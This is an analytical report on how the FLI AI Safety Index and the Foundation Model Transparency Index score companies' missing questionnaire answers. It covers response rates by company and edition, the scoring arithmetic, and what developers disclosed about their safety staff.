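# Company questionnaires and missing answers in AI safety indices

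## The two indices and how they turn evidence into scores

AI safety indices are public scorecards that compare AI developers on how they manage the risks of their systems, or on how much they reveal about them. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, so two groups that publish such scorecards also question the companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, sends out a survey for its AI Safety Index. A team of university researchers asks developers to write reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). Companies often leave some or all of the questions unanswered, and each group has to decide how to score the missing answers.

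For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies roughly how many full-time-equivalent technical staff work in their safety research teams (two half-time workers count as one). Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only one of them, Z.ai, appears to have given a figure, "10+". Z.ai is a Chinese developer listed as Zhipu AI in the first two editions. The reviewers still had to grade all nine companies, even though a missing headcount could mean that a company has hardly any safety staff or that it has hundreds and would rather not say.

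### Who makes the indices, and why

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, and hopes that public grades will push companies towards safer practice. It published the first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024, covering six companies. The second edition followed in summer 2025. The third, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025, and the fourth in July 2026. FLI calls this schedule biannual, which roughly fits four editions in nineteen months. In early December 2026 its website still listed the Summer 2026 edition as current.

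A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton produces the FMTI, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large, general models that their developers or others adapt into many products. The team released editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls the effort annual, though the editions came seven and nineteen months apart. It also discloses that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025. It says that the team had settled the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

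The FMTI team scores disclosure, so a developer that keeps its energy use secret correctly gets a zero for energy disclosure. FLI grades safety practice, and a company's disclosures are only partial evidence of that. FLI concedes that companies control what outsiders see, which makes it hard to tell a company that hides good practice from one that has little good practice.

In 2024, FLI used companies' FMTI results as one of the indicators in its Transparency & Communication domain, so a company's dealings with the Stanford-based FMTI team could indirectly affect its FLI grade.

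### From evidence to grade at FLI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) starts by choosing indicators, each a fairly narrow topic such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. For Summer 2026 it used 37, including 35 kept from the previous edition. It sorts them into six domains, which in 2026 were Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing.

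FLI's staff then collect evidence, mostly through desk research on model documentation, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results, and press reports. They add answers from the survey, which is mostly multiple choice and has 35 questions according to FLI's methods chapter but 34 on the form itself. The staff put all the evidence into grading sheets, which explain what each indicator covers, why it matters, and what FLI found for each company. They mark the parts that came from the survey.

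The sheets go to a panel of outside experts, seven of them in 2026, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. FLI picks people who have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and assigns them to the domains they know. Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain. FLI supplies a written scale for each domain and asks reviewers to grade companies against that absolute standard rather than against the other companies. On the 2024 scale for Risk Assessment, a C meant a serious effort "with notable limitations", and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged in risk assessment. The scale has no mark for "cannot tell", so a reviewer must still choose a letter for the domain when a cell is empty.

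Each reviewer decides how much an empty cell counts. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one expert may treat a missing safety framework as decisive while another looks mainly at benchmark results. In the published comments, reviewers interpret the same gap differently. On Governance & Accountability in 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at these companies. FLI publishes averages and selected comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside FLI can tell how either interpretation affected the grades.

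FLI converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Neighbouring grades are mostly about 0.3 apart. This report calls that gap a grade step, and a full 1.0 a grade point. The gap is larger at the bottom of the scale, between a D- (0.7) and an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for a domain to get the domain score, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score.

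Anthropic's line in the 2024 scorecard from the Future of Life Institute gives a worked example.

| Domain (2024) | Anthropic's score | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.67 | C+ |
| Current Harms | 2.83 | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.67 | D+ |
| Existential Safety Strategy | 1.57 | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | 2.42 | C+ |
| Transparency & Communication | 1.63 | D+ |
| Overall | 2.13 | C |

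The six scores add up to 12.79, and a sixth of that is 2.13. Because each domain carries one sixth of the weight, a change of one grade step in a single domain moves the overall score by only 0.05, and a full grade point moves it by about 0.17. The one-step deduction FLI announced in 2024 for ignoring the survey could therefore lower a company's overall score by at most 0.05.

Equal domain weights also give indicators unequal influence. In 2026 Safety Frameworks had four indicators and Information Sharing had ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one Safety Frameworks indicator would decide about 4 percent of the overall score and one Information Sharing indicator less than 2 percent. Indicators have no fixed weights, so these figures are rough, but a gap in a small domain can plausibly lower the overall score more than the same gap in a large one.

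The numerical scores are a better basis for comparison than the letter grades, because small differences in how a reviewer treats a missing answer can change a company's letter. FLI seems to round down when it turns an average back into a letter. Anthropic's 2.67 became a C+, although it was only 0.03 short of a B-. In 2026 OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 of a C+, and FLI printed that score as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its results chapter.

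### From evidence to points at the FMTI

The FMTI team scores each developer on 100 one-point indicators and adds up the points, without a panel or letter grades. Wan and colleagues list 34 indicators on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use after release. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient answer. One indicator is whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to build the model. Developers earn a point only for a sufficient disclosure, with no partial credit. In 2025 IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

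Two team members score every indicator for every company separately. In 2025 that made 1,300 pairs of scores, and the two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of them. They settled the remaining 138 by discussion. The team then sends each company its provisional scores, including companies that never submitted a report, and gives it a week for a first response. Companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points to a final mean of 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the average company's total came from this exchange.

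A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy its training run used, because the cloud provider has the figures. Under a rule in the 2025 edition, the team now awards the point if the developer says it lacks the information and names the party that has it. If the developer says nothing, it gets zero.

Readers can check this method. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can change that one point and recompute the total, which is impossible with FLI's grades. But the method is crude, since disclosing water use counts as much as naming the outside parties that assessed the model's risks. A developer with a good but secret whistleblower policy also scores the same on that indicator as one with no policy, because developers earn the point by disclosing their policy.

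### Five kinds of missing answer

The word "missing" covers several different situations, and the later comparisons depend on separating them.

Company-level non-response means that a company returns no survey or report. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records this on the "survey engagement" line of its evidence sheets, where it entered "None received" for xAI in 2026. The same company may respond on one occasion and not on another. Z.ai returned FLI's 2026 survey but did not reply when the FMTI team wrote to it in 2025. Some companies refuse and give a reason. Wan and colleagues report that one said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

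Question-level non-response means that a company returns the survey but leaves a question blank or does not give the information requested. In 2026, for example, Anthropic answered the question on safety staff with a list of teams but no headcount. FLI tells companies in its instructions that they may skip questions that would be "difficult/inconvenient" to answer, and that it plans to publish every response in full.

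In a referral, a company points the index maker to public material instead of answering the questions. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all did this in 2024. Z.ai and Google DeepMind were borderline cases in the 2026 survey. They chose "No changes since last year" on whistleblowing, which let them skip the rest of a 16-question section and left readers to consult older answers.

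"Does not apply" means that a question has no possible answer for a particular company. In 2026, FLI asked companies whether they had tested their newest model after deliberately training it to excel at dangerous tasks, and then which risks those tests covered. OpenAI replied that it had done no such testing on GPT-5.5. A reviewer can grade that reply, but OpenAI's blank on the second question adds no information.

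"No evidence found" means that the index makers searched and found nothing. For example, FLI's 2026 entry for Google DeepMind under published rules for model behaviour is "No detailed specification available". Such entries can be wrong because searches miss things. Wan and colleagues tested this on the six companies for which they had to compile reports themselves, by running an AI agent over the same public sources. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed for an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. It also missed information that the humans had found, for an average of 8 indicators.

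All five can leave the same blank in a table, but they justify different scores. A referral usually points to material that a reviewer can grade. Giving a company zero on a question that does not apply to it would penalize the company for the questionnaire's design. "No evidence found" justifies a low grade only if the evidence would probably have surfaced had it existed, which is a fair assumption for a public rulebook but a poor one for a staffing budget.

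xAI returned no survey, so a single choice or oversight left all 34 answers blank, and those blanks don't show which question, if any, was awkward. Anthropic left out its headcount but answered other questions in the same section, so that blank is more informative about the headcount in particular. Counting each blank as a separate evasion would miss this difference and give xAI 34 evasions and Anthropic one.

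A single company can have several kinds of missing answer at once. In 2026 Google DeepMind appears to have left the staffing question blank, and it referred FLI to the previous year on whistleblowing. FLI also found no behaviour specification for its model. It would be correct to count three missing answers for Google DeepMind, but the count would tell readers very little about how safely the company works.

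## Which companies answered, edition by edition

FLI has sent out its survey four times, to between six and nine companies each time, and received 15 completed forms from 30 requests. All 15 came from the six companies it has covered since 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which it added later, have never returned one.

### FLI's survey

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
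|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | No reply |
| OpenAI | Declined | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Referred | No reply | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Referred | No reply | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Referred | No reply | No reply | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not covered | No reply | No reply | No reply |
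| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | Not covered | No reply | No reply |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No reply |
| Forms returned | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

"Answered" means only that the company returned the form, possibly with many blanks. "No reply" means that FLI lists the company as not submitting a response. In its methods chapters since 2024, FLI has not separated companies that ignored the email from those that wrote back to refuse, so some "no reply" companies may have declined.

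The first survey was by far the longest, with 85 questions in seven categories. The Future of Life Institute published the completed forms along with the emails from companies that had not filled one in. Anthropic wrote that a list of its policies, blog posts and Senate testimony contained answers to many of the questions. Google DeepMind sent links sorted under headings from the survey. Meta sent five links "in the interim" but did not complete a survey until 2026. OpenAI declined to share anything.

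xAI and Z.ai filled in the form, and FLI noted that both had shared information that was not public. Neither was forthcoming throughout. Z.ai wrote "Not convenient to disclose" against three of the governance questions. FLI asked whether an internal body reviews decisions to release powerful models, and xAI's respondent wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk, who founded the company. On internal audits the same person wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". FLI's grading sheets identify this as Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. So one adviser who was willing to fill in a form seems to account for at least part of xAI's good record in 2024.

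Five of the six original companies have changed their behaviour at least once. Z.ai is the exception.

OpenAI was the first company to change how it responded. By summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had cut the survey from 85 questions to 34, and OpenAI returned it. The shorter form may have helped, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta submitted nothing, according to FLI. All three had at least sent links in response to the longer version.

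Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had not completed the survey in June, did so in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had kept the summer's questions and cut the response time from 20 days to 18, so neither the questions nor the deadline can explain the change. Anthropic also had no poor ranking to improve, because it had come first in the summer without answering. FLI's published praise and criticism may have played some part. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI credited both companies with greater transparency for completing the survey and told Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to do the same. Meta did so in the next edition, but the other two did not.

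xAI went the other way. It had answered the same 34 questions twice in 2025, so the 2026 survey, which FLI had changed only slightly, could hardly have puzzled it. FLI sent that survey on 20 April 2026 and went on collecting evidence until 3 June. The Future of Life Institute then wrote that xAI had failed to submit "for the first time since the first edition". A reader could take this to mean that xAI had also missed the first edition, but xAI answered all three earlier surveys, and 2026 was its first miss.

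### Reading the response rate

The share of companies answering rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 43 percent and then 62.5 percent in 2025, and fell to 56 percent in 2026. These percentages depend a good deal on which companies FLI chose to grade. Among the six companies in every edition, the number answering rose from two in 2024 to three and then five in 2025. It stayed at five in 2026, when Meta answered and xAI did not. The share fell that year because FLI added Mistral, under a rule that the index should cover at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

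FLI mostly selects companies by how well their models rank on a public leaderboard, with some exceptions. It kept Meta in the Winter 2025 edition although Meta no longer had a frontier model, and it made a similar exception for DeepSeek in 2026. Neither company answered the questionnaire in those editions. If FLI had applied the leaderboard test strictly, it would have excluded both. Without Meta, the Winter 2025 response rate would have been 71 percent instead of 62.5 percent, and FLI would have dropped Meta just before it began to answer.

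FLI's December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced in its subtitle that "five leading companies participated in the scorecard's survey for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were answering for the first time. xAI and Z.ai had answered both earlier surveys, and OpenAI had answered the one in summer 2025. The subtitle is wrong if it means that all five were new, but true if it means that this was the first edition in which five companies answered, which is perhaps what FLI intended. The body of the release adds to the confusion by listing all eight graded companies as "participating", including the three that had not returned the survey.

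Press coverage from the same week is more accurate on this point. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that four of the five American companies were now responding, all except Meta. That count is correct if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted as American because of its parent company. Four of the five also responded in 2026, when the exception was xAI.

In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads FLI, was encouraged that more than half of the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. "It shows that they care," Tegmark said. Early interest was a little higher than he described, since two companies had filled in an 85-question form and three others had sent material. More than half had also taken part in the previous edition. Returning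 a form is weak evidence of caring about safety, since a company can leave much of it blank.

### The FMTI's requests for reports

The FMTI team changed what it asked of developers between editions, so its three editions are harder to compare.

In October 2023 the team did not ask developers for reports, so none could be missing. It scored ten developers using public information, sent them their scores, and gave them two weeks to object, though they did not have to respond.

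The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), used reports from developers instead of web searches. Searching took a lot of work, could miss information, and turned up scattered statements that were hard to match to particular indicators. Developers know their own models best and can disclose information they have never published. In December 2023 and January 2024 the team contacted the leadership of 19 developers and asked each for a report on all 100 indicators. Fourteen sent one in February.

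For the third edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team prepared reports itself for six more (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The other ten do not appear in the index.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Scored from public sources | Submitted | Submitted |
| IBM, Writer | Not covered | Submitted | Submitted |
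| Anthropic | Scored from public sources | Submitted | Team-prepared report |
| Mistral | Not covered | Submitted | Team-prepared report |
| xAI | Not covered | Asked, did not submit | Team-prepared report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney | Not covered | Not covered | Team-prepared report |
| Hugging Face and partners, Stability AI | Scored from public sources | Submitted | Not scored |
| Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft | Not covered | Submitted | Not scored |
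| Cohere, Inflection | Scored from public sources | Declined | Not scored |
| 01.AI, Databricks | Not covered | Asked, did not submit | Not scored |
| Z.ai | Not covered | Not covered | No reply, not scored |
| Reports submitted | None requested | 14 of 19 asked | 7 of 23 asked |

Hugging Face appears in two editions, with different partners. In 2023 the team scored a model that Hugging Face had built with BigScience, a research collaboration, and in 2024 one that it had built with ServiceNow and another collaboration, BigCode.

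Seven of the 23 companies that the FMTI team contacted in 2025 submitted reports. That is 30 percent, compared with 74 percent in the previous edition, while participation in FLI's survey was rising. Wan and colleagues write that the majority of companies submitted reports in 2025, which is true of the 13 companies they scored, since seven of those submitted.

Part of the fall comes from a change in which companies were asked. Of the ten companies that were asked for a report in 2024 and scored in 2025, nine submitted one in 2024 and seven in 2025, a much smaller decline. Anthropic and Mistral were the two that submitted in 2024 but not in 2025. This comparison makes the FMTI's response rate look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out any company that the team approached in both years but did not score in 2025.

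The seven companies that submitted reports to the FMTI in 2025 had all submitted in 2024, so the index kept some of its early participants but gained no new ones. By contrast, four companies that did not fill in FLI's first survey filled in a later one.

The request was also more demanding in 2025. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added some on how developers acquire data and how people use the models. A company that had prepared a report in 2024 could not send it again with only the dates changed. Some companies may have decided that the result was not worth the work, though that is a guess.

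### Answering one index and not the other

FLI grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, while the FMTI team scores their parent companies, Google and Alibaba. If each pair counts as one company, the FMTI team approached all nine companies in FLI's Summer 2026 edition for its own 2025 edition. The companies' latest responses to the two indices were as follows.

| | Submitted an FMTI report in 2025 | Submitted no FMTI report in 2025 |
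|---|---|---|
| Returned FLI's 2026 survey | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Z.ai |
| Did not return FLI's 2026 survey | None | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Anthropic is the most striking case, because it has ranked first in every edition of FLI's index and has a reputation for publishing a lot. It submitted an FMTI report in 2024 but not in 2025. The dates make this look less like a preference for FLI. Anthropic also didn't complete FLI's summer survey in June 2025. The FMTI team had settled its 2025 scores before October, so Anthropic must have missed or declined the request for a report by then. It first completed an FLI survey in the second half of October. It may simply have become more willing to fill in questionnaires late in 2025, in which case the next FMTI edition would be a better test of whether it treats the two indices differently.

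A company can also submit a report and still be less open than one that does not. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, but Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned points on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on others too. The two exceptions were a programme that pays people for finding flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

For a while, Meta did the opposite of Anthropic. It sent the FMTI team a report in both 2024 and 2025 but answered neither of FLI's 2025 surveys. OpenAI similarly reported to the FMTI team in February 2024 and later that year declined to take part in FLI's first index. Neither company can have had a general policy against outside questionnaires. xAI has answered FLI three times but has never sent the FMTI team a report.

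These differences make it risky to treat not answering as a fixed trait of a company. The FMTI's 2025 list puts Anthropic and Z.ai among the companies that did not answer and Meta among those that did, while FLI's list from the same winter shows the opposite for all three. This may be partly because the two requests take different kinds of effort. FLI's survey is mostly multiple choice, while an FMTI report calls for specific disclosures, many of them about training data and computing power that companies regard as commercial secrets. A company with good things to report about whistleblowing could reasonably find FLI's survey much easier.

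### Chinese developers

FLI has asked Chinese companies to complete its survey nine times and has received four responses, all from Z.ai. It has asked other companies 21 times and has received 11. The response rates, 44 and 52 percent, are not very different given how few companies there are. The Chinese companies differ more from one another. Z.ai is the only company that has answered every time, while DeepSeek has missed three surveys and Alibaba Cloud two.

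The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its Summer 2025 edition that its method was "rather Western-centric". It argued that self-governance and information-sharing matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese firms have less reason to regulate themselves because they already face rules on generative AI. It also said it might miss or misread Chinese documents. These are sensible cautions about the grades, but they explain less well which companies answer the survey. Z.ai answered and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not, though all three work under the same laws and in the same business culture. Mistral and xAI, which are outside China, also did not answer in 2026.

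Whether a company answers might depend more on its closeness to FLI's cause than on its nationality. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed an FLI statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Musk had signed FLI's open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and xAI was the other company to fill in the 2024 form. But these are only two cases, and xAI did not return a survey in 2026, despite whatever sympathy Musk has for FLI's aims.

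No Chinese developer has yet submitted a report to the FMTI. The team asked 01.AI, a Beijing company, in the 2024 round, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in the 2025 round. Z.ai's absence from that index is the clearest sign that it answers FLI consistently because of something specific to FLI or its form, rather than a general habit of answering.

### The reasons companies have given

Few companies have explained in public why they did not answer.

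The most direct explanations for missing answers are two that the FMTI team recorded in 2025. One company said its team was busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Neither reason implies weak safety practice, although a company with something to hide could also claim a lack of time. In 2024 Cohere and Inflection declined, which Bommasani and colleagues note in a footnote without giving a reason. 01.AI, Databricks and xAI also did not submit reports in that round, for unknown reasons.

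The referrals to published documents that FLI received in 2024 implied that the answers were already public, which was only partly true. FLI had written the survey to bring out things that companies had not yet disclosed, so published documents could not answer many of its questions. Google DeepMind may have said more. FLI trimmed the emails to their substance before printing them, and the printed part of Google DeepMind's begins "With that in mind", so FLI evidently cut something before it. It is impossible to tell whether the missing lines gave a reason for not filling in the form. FLI printed a single sentence about OpenAI's refusal, saying that the company had declined to share information.

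Among the companies that did not answer in 2026, only Mistral's view of the index is on record. Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source work. Its models are open-weight, meaning customers can download and run them, and it argued that those customers can build whatever safety controls they need in their own setting. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Mistral did not give this objection to FLI's grading as its reason for leaving the survey unanswered. It would be a weak reason anyway, because Mistral sent the FMTI team a full report in 2024 on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and five of the other 13 developers that reported that year were also scored on open-weight models.

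Axios also noted that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A company might understandably decline to answer because it does not want to be associated with a campaign, or because it expects a low grade whatever it writes. None of the companies that did not answer has publicly given either reason, and no stated reason of any kind is known for xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in 2026, or for any company that left FLI's two 2025 surveys unanswered.

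## What the surveys ask about safety staff and what companies answered

Most companies that return a questionnaire still don't disclose their staffing or spending. FLI has asked about safety staff in all four editions of its index, but only Z.ai and xAI have ever given it a number. It asked far more about safety staff in 2024 than it has since.

### Staff and money in the 2024 survey

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 survey had 78 questions and seven comment boxes, numbered together from 1 to 85. Ten of the questions dealt at least partly with the people, money or time that a company puts into safety and security. Some of these concerned penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into a company's systems or buildings to find weak points. An internal red team does similar work with the company's own staff.

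| What FLI asked in 2024 | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity experts working on frontier AI, February 2024 (FTE) | 50 | 0 |
| Budget for outside penetration tests, 2023 | 200,000 yuan, one test per quarter | Blank |
| Separate budget for physical penetration tests, 2023 | 200,000 yuan | Blank |
| Internal red team, 2023 | 5 people, 4 weeks of work in all | Blank |
| Resources of any internal body that reviews model releases | No such body | No such body |
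| Size of any internal audit team | No such team | No team, one adviser sits in on meetings |
| Number of outside safety researchers with free or cheap access to its models | None | Blank |
| Time spent consulting experts on six kinds of risk | Over 200 hours on manipulation, under 200 each on cyberattacks and discrimination, none on the rest | None |
| Safety team and its size (FTE) | 50 | "Not yet but interviews starting" |
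| Share of technical staff on a safety team | 5% | Blank |
| Researchers working on better watermarks for AI output (FTE) | 5 | Blank |

Six of these rows have only one answer in FLI's appendix, and it is probably Z.ai's each time. The budgets are in yuan, and the answer that 5 percent of staff work on a safety team is unlikely to be xAI's, because xAI had no safety team.

Z.ai's 50 cybersecurity experts seem to be the same people as its 50-person safety team, which it called the Information Security Center. One of them monitored networks and fixed vulnerabilities, one handled compliance with security rules, and the other 48 worked on "content security", which means controlling what the models produce. So perhaps two of the 50 did what FLI meant by cybersecurity. Nothing in the description suggests that any of them researched how to keep more advanced systems under control. The 5 percent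 figure fits the same 50 people if Z.ai had about 1,000 technical staff.

Z.ai's penetration-test budget, about 28,000 US dollars, is the only amount any company has given in reply to an FLI question about its budget. Z.ai entered the same figure for physical tests, so it may have reported one budget twice.

xAI's zero is a real answer, and a frank one. A reader can conclude that in February 2024 the company had nobody working on the security of its frontier models, which is much more than a blank would have revealed.

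None of the 78 questions was about computing power for safety research. FLI had reason to ask, because its grading sheets that year quoted a 2023 OpenAI plan to use "vast amounts of compute" to automate research on aligning AI with human intentions. For such work, a team's share of the company's chips could matter as much as its headcount. OpenAI broke up the team behind the plan in 2024.

### One staffing question since 2025

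By summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute had dropped all the budget questions and the whole cybersecurity section from its survey. It now says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

The 2026 form has four sections. According to their headings, they contain 16 questions on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on the use of models inside the company, and 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams, for a total of 34. But the section on outside testing has seven questions, including a new one on the testers' independence, which probably explains why FLI's methods chapter gives the total as 35. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing, and one is about the size of safety teams.

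FLI has used the same wording for that question since summer 2025. It is addressed to companies with "one or more teams focused primarily on technical AI safety research". As examples of such research, FLI lists work on supervising systems that humans struggle to check, tests for dangerous capabilities, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. For each team, the company should give:

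1. the team's name, and its website if it has one;
2. its mission and scope, separating "immediate product safety", such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, from "forward-looking/fundamental research";
3. the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff, meaning researchers and research engineers, with each person counted only once, under their primary team.

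None of the 37 indicators in the 2026 index is about the size or budget of safety teams. The reviewers received the survey answers with the grading sheets, so a reviewer who cared about headcount could consider it, probably under Existential Safety.

The rest of the 2026 form mentions money only in passing. One question on whistleblowing covers how investigators of reports get technical expertise, and one option is a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the three companies that completed the section, did not tick that option, although all three had said in an earlier answer that their investigators could bring in outside experts without approval. Perhaps the investigators have the authority but no money set aside for it, or perhaps the respondents read the two questions differently.

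The FMTI team does not ask directly about safety staff or safety spending either. Two of the 100 indicators in its 2025 edition come close. They score whether a developer discloses how it divides computing power among its teams and how it organises the employees who build and release its model. Full disclosure on either would probably show how much goes to safety, but a company with three safety researchers could score as well as one with three hundred.

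### The answers since 2025

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined as "company confidential" | "20~30" across three teams | "10+" in one team |
| xAI | 4 (teams of 3 and 1) | Apparently blank | No survey |
| OpenAI | Areas of work, no number | Teams and projects, no number | Teams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
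| Google DeepMind | No survey | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |

Only three of the 13 forms that companies returned in these three editions contain a headcount. Six describe teams or areas of work without giving a number, three seem to have a blank cell, and one contains an outright refusal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have had the top three grades in every edition, have never given FLI a headcount in the survey.

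OpenAI's answers have become more detailed but still don't give a headcount. In summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, it wrote only that it had multiple teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance. By the winter it named two leaders and listed seven subteams and projects. Its 2026 list adds only Preparedness, its programme on severe risks. One of the listed projects is called "Automating Alignment". If OpenAI increasingly uses AI to do this research, headcount will become a worse measure of its effort and computing power a better one.

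Anthropic used almost the same sentence in both editions, with the same links. It said it began as a safety research lab and listed alignment science, interpretability, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. The list ends with "and more", so a reader cannot count the teams or the people in them.

In 2026 Meta named one or more teams for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, plus one for AI security. It did not describe the teams' missions or give staff numbers, and instead linked to a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

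Google DeepMind's blanks may not all mean that the company gave no answer, because the Future of Life Institute's 2026 appendix seems to contain at least one copying error. In OpenAI's column, the answer on whether the company released the same model it had tested is about 3.1 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, and the same text appears in Google DeepMind's column. A similar mix-up could have deleted an answer. But Google DeepMind's cell on safety teams also appears to be empty in the Winter 2025 edition, and the same mistake is unlikely to have happened twice. In 2026 the company also seems to have left blank the neighbouring questions on its plan for controlling human-level AI, its emergency response, and readable model reasoning, so it may have skipped much of that section without singling out staffing.

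In 2026, OpenAI volunteered funding figures, which FLI had not asked for. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed an initial 25 billion dollars to curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least 1 billion of that within twelve months of March 2026. OpenAI also mentioned a 2 million dollar grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health. It did not say how the 25 billion is divided between medicine and AI, and none of these figures shows what the company spends on its own safety teams.

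### What the numbers count

Z.ai's headcounts do not show that its safety staff shrank, because the company counted a different group each time. The 50 people it reported in 2024 were mostly content-security staff. In late 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people in three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training, and when FLI asked about the teams' mission, Z.ai wrote "We prefer not to say". The 2026 figure of "10+" covers only a Safety Center and has no upper limit, so it could describe a team of 25.

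Z.ai described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and running classifiers that catch harmful content. FLI had asked about teams that focus mainly on safety research. On a strict reading, Z.ai reported no such team in 2026, and the only number in that year's survey is not the one FLI asked for.

FLI's wording adds to the confusion. Its examples of immediate product safety include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use RLHF to make chatbots helpful as well as harmless, and it is part of post-training, the work on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. So Z.ai had some basis for including its post-training team in Winter 2025. A company with a large post-training department could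 do the same and truthfully report hundreds of safety staff.

xAI's answer in summer 2025 was the clearest that FLI has received. It listed three people under the name "AI Safety Engineer" and one under "Product Safety". Even so, xAI described the work of the three as both fundamental research and improvements such as jailbreak prevention. The number of people doing forward-looking research could be anything up to three. Together with the 2024 form, in which xAI had no safety team yet, the answer at least shows growth from nobody to four.

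FLI asks for full-time equivalents, which normally measure working time, but it also tells companies to count each person once, under their primary team. A company with 40 product engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety has 10 FTE of safety work, but would report none under this rule. A company that puts the same effort into a separate safety department would report 10. The answer therefore depends on how a company organises its staff as well as on how much safety work they do.

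It is also unclear how much of a large corporation the question covers. In 2024 FLI told large corporations to answer for the units that develop and deploy frontier models. The introduction to the 2026 form doesn't include that instruction, so Meta, for example, could count the safety researchers in its AI laboratory or those in the whole company.

Even an accurate count of safety researchers is hard to interpret without the total number of technical staff. Ten safety researchers would be 20% of a technical staff of 50 but only 0.2% of a staff of 5,000. The Future of Life Institute asked for this share in 2024 but not afterwards. That year it also considered giving an extra third of a grade point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It decided against this to keep the method simple, and noted that the ranking would have been the same either way.

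### How the instructions shape the answers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets companies skip questions, plans to publish every answer in full, and asks companies not to share confidential information. A company that treats its safety headcount as confidential can therefore either make the figure public or leave it out, so some missing numbers are to be expected. FLI's instructions offer no way to give a number only to the reviewers, or to have FLI publish only a total for all companies. In summer 2025, Z.ai called the matter confidential and declined to answer, which is what the 2026 instructions recommend.

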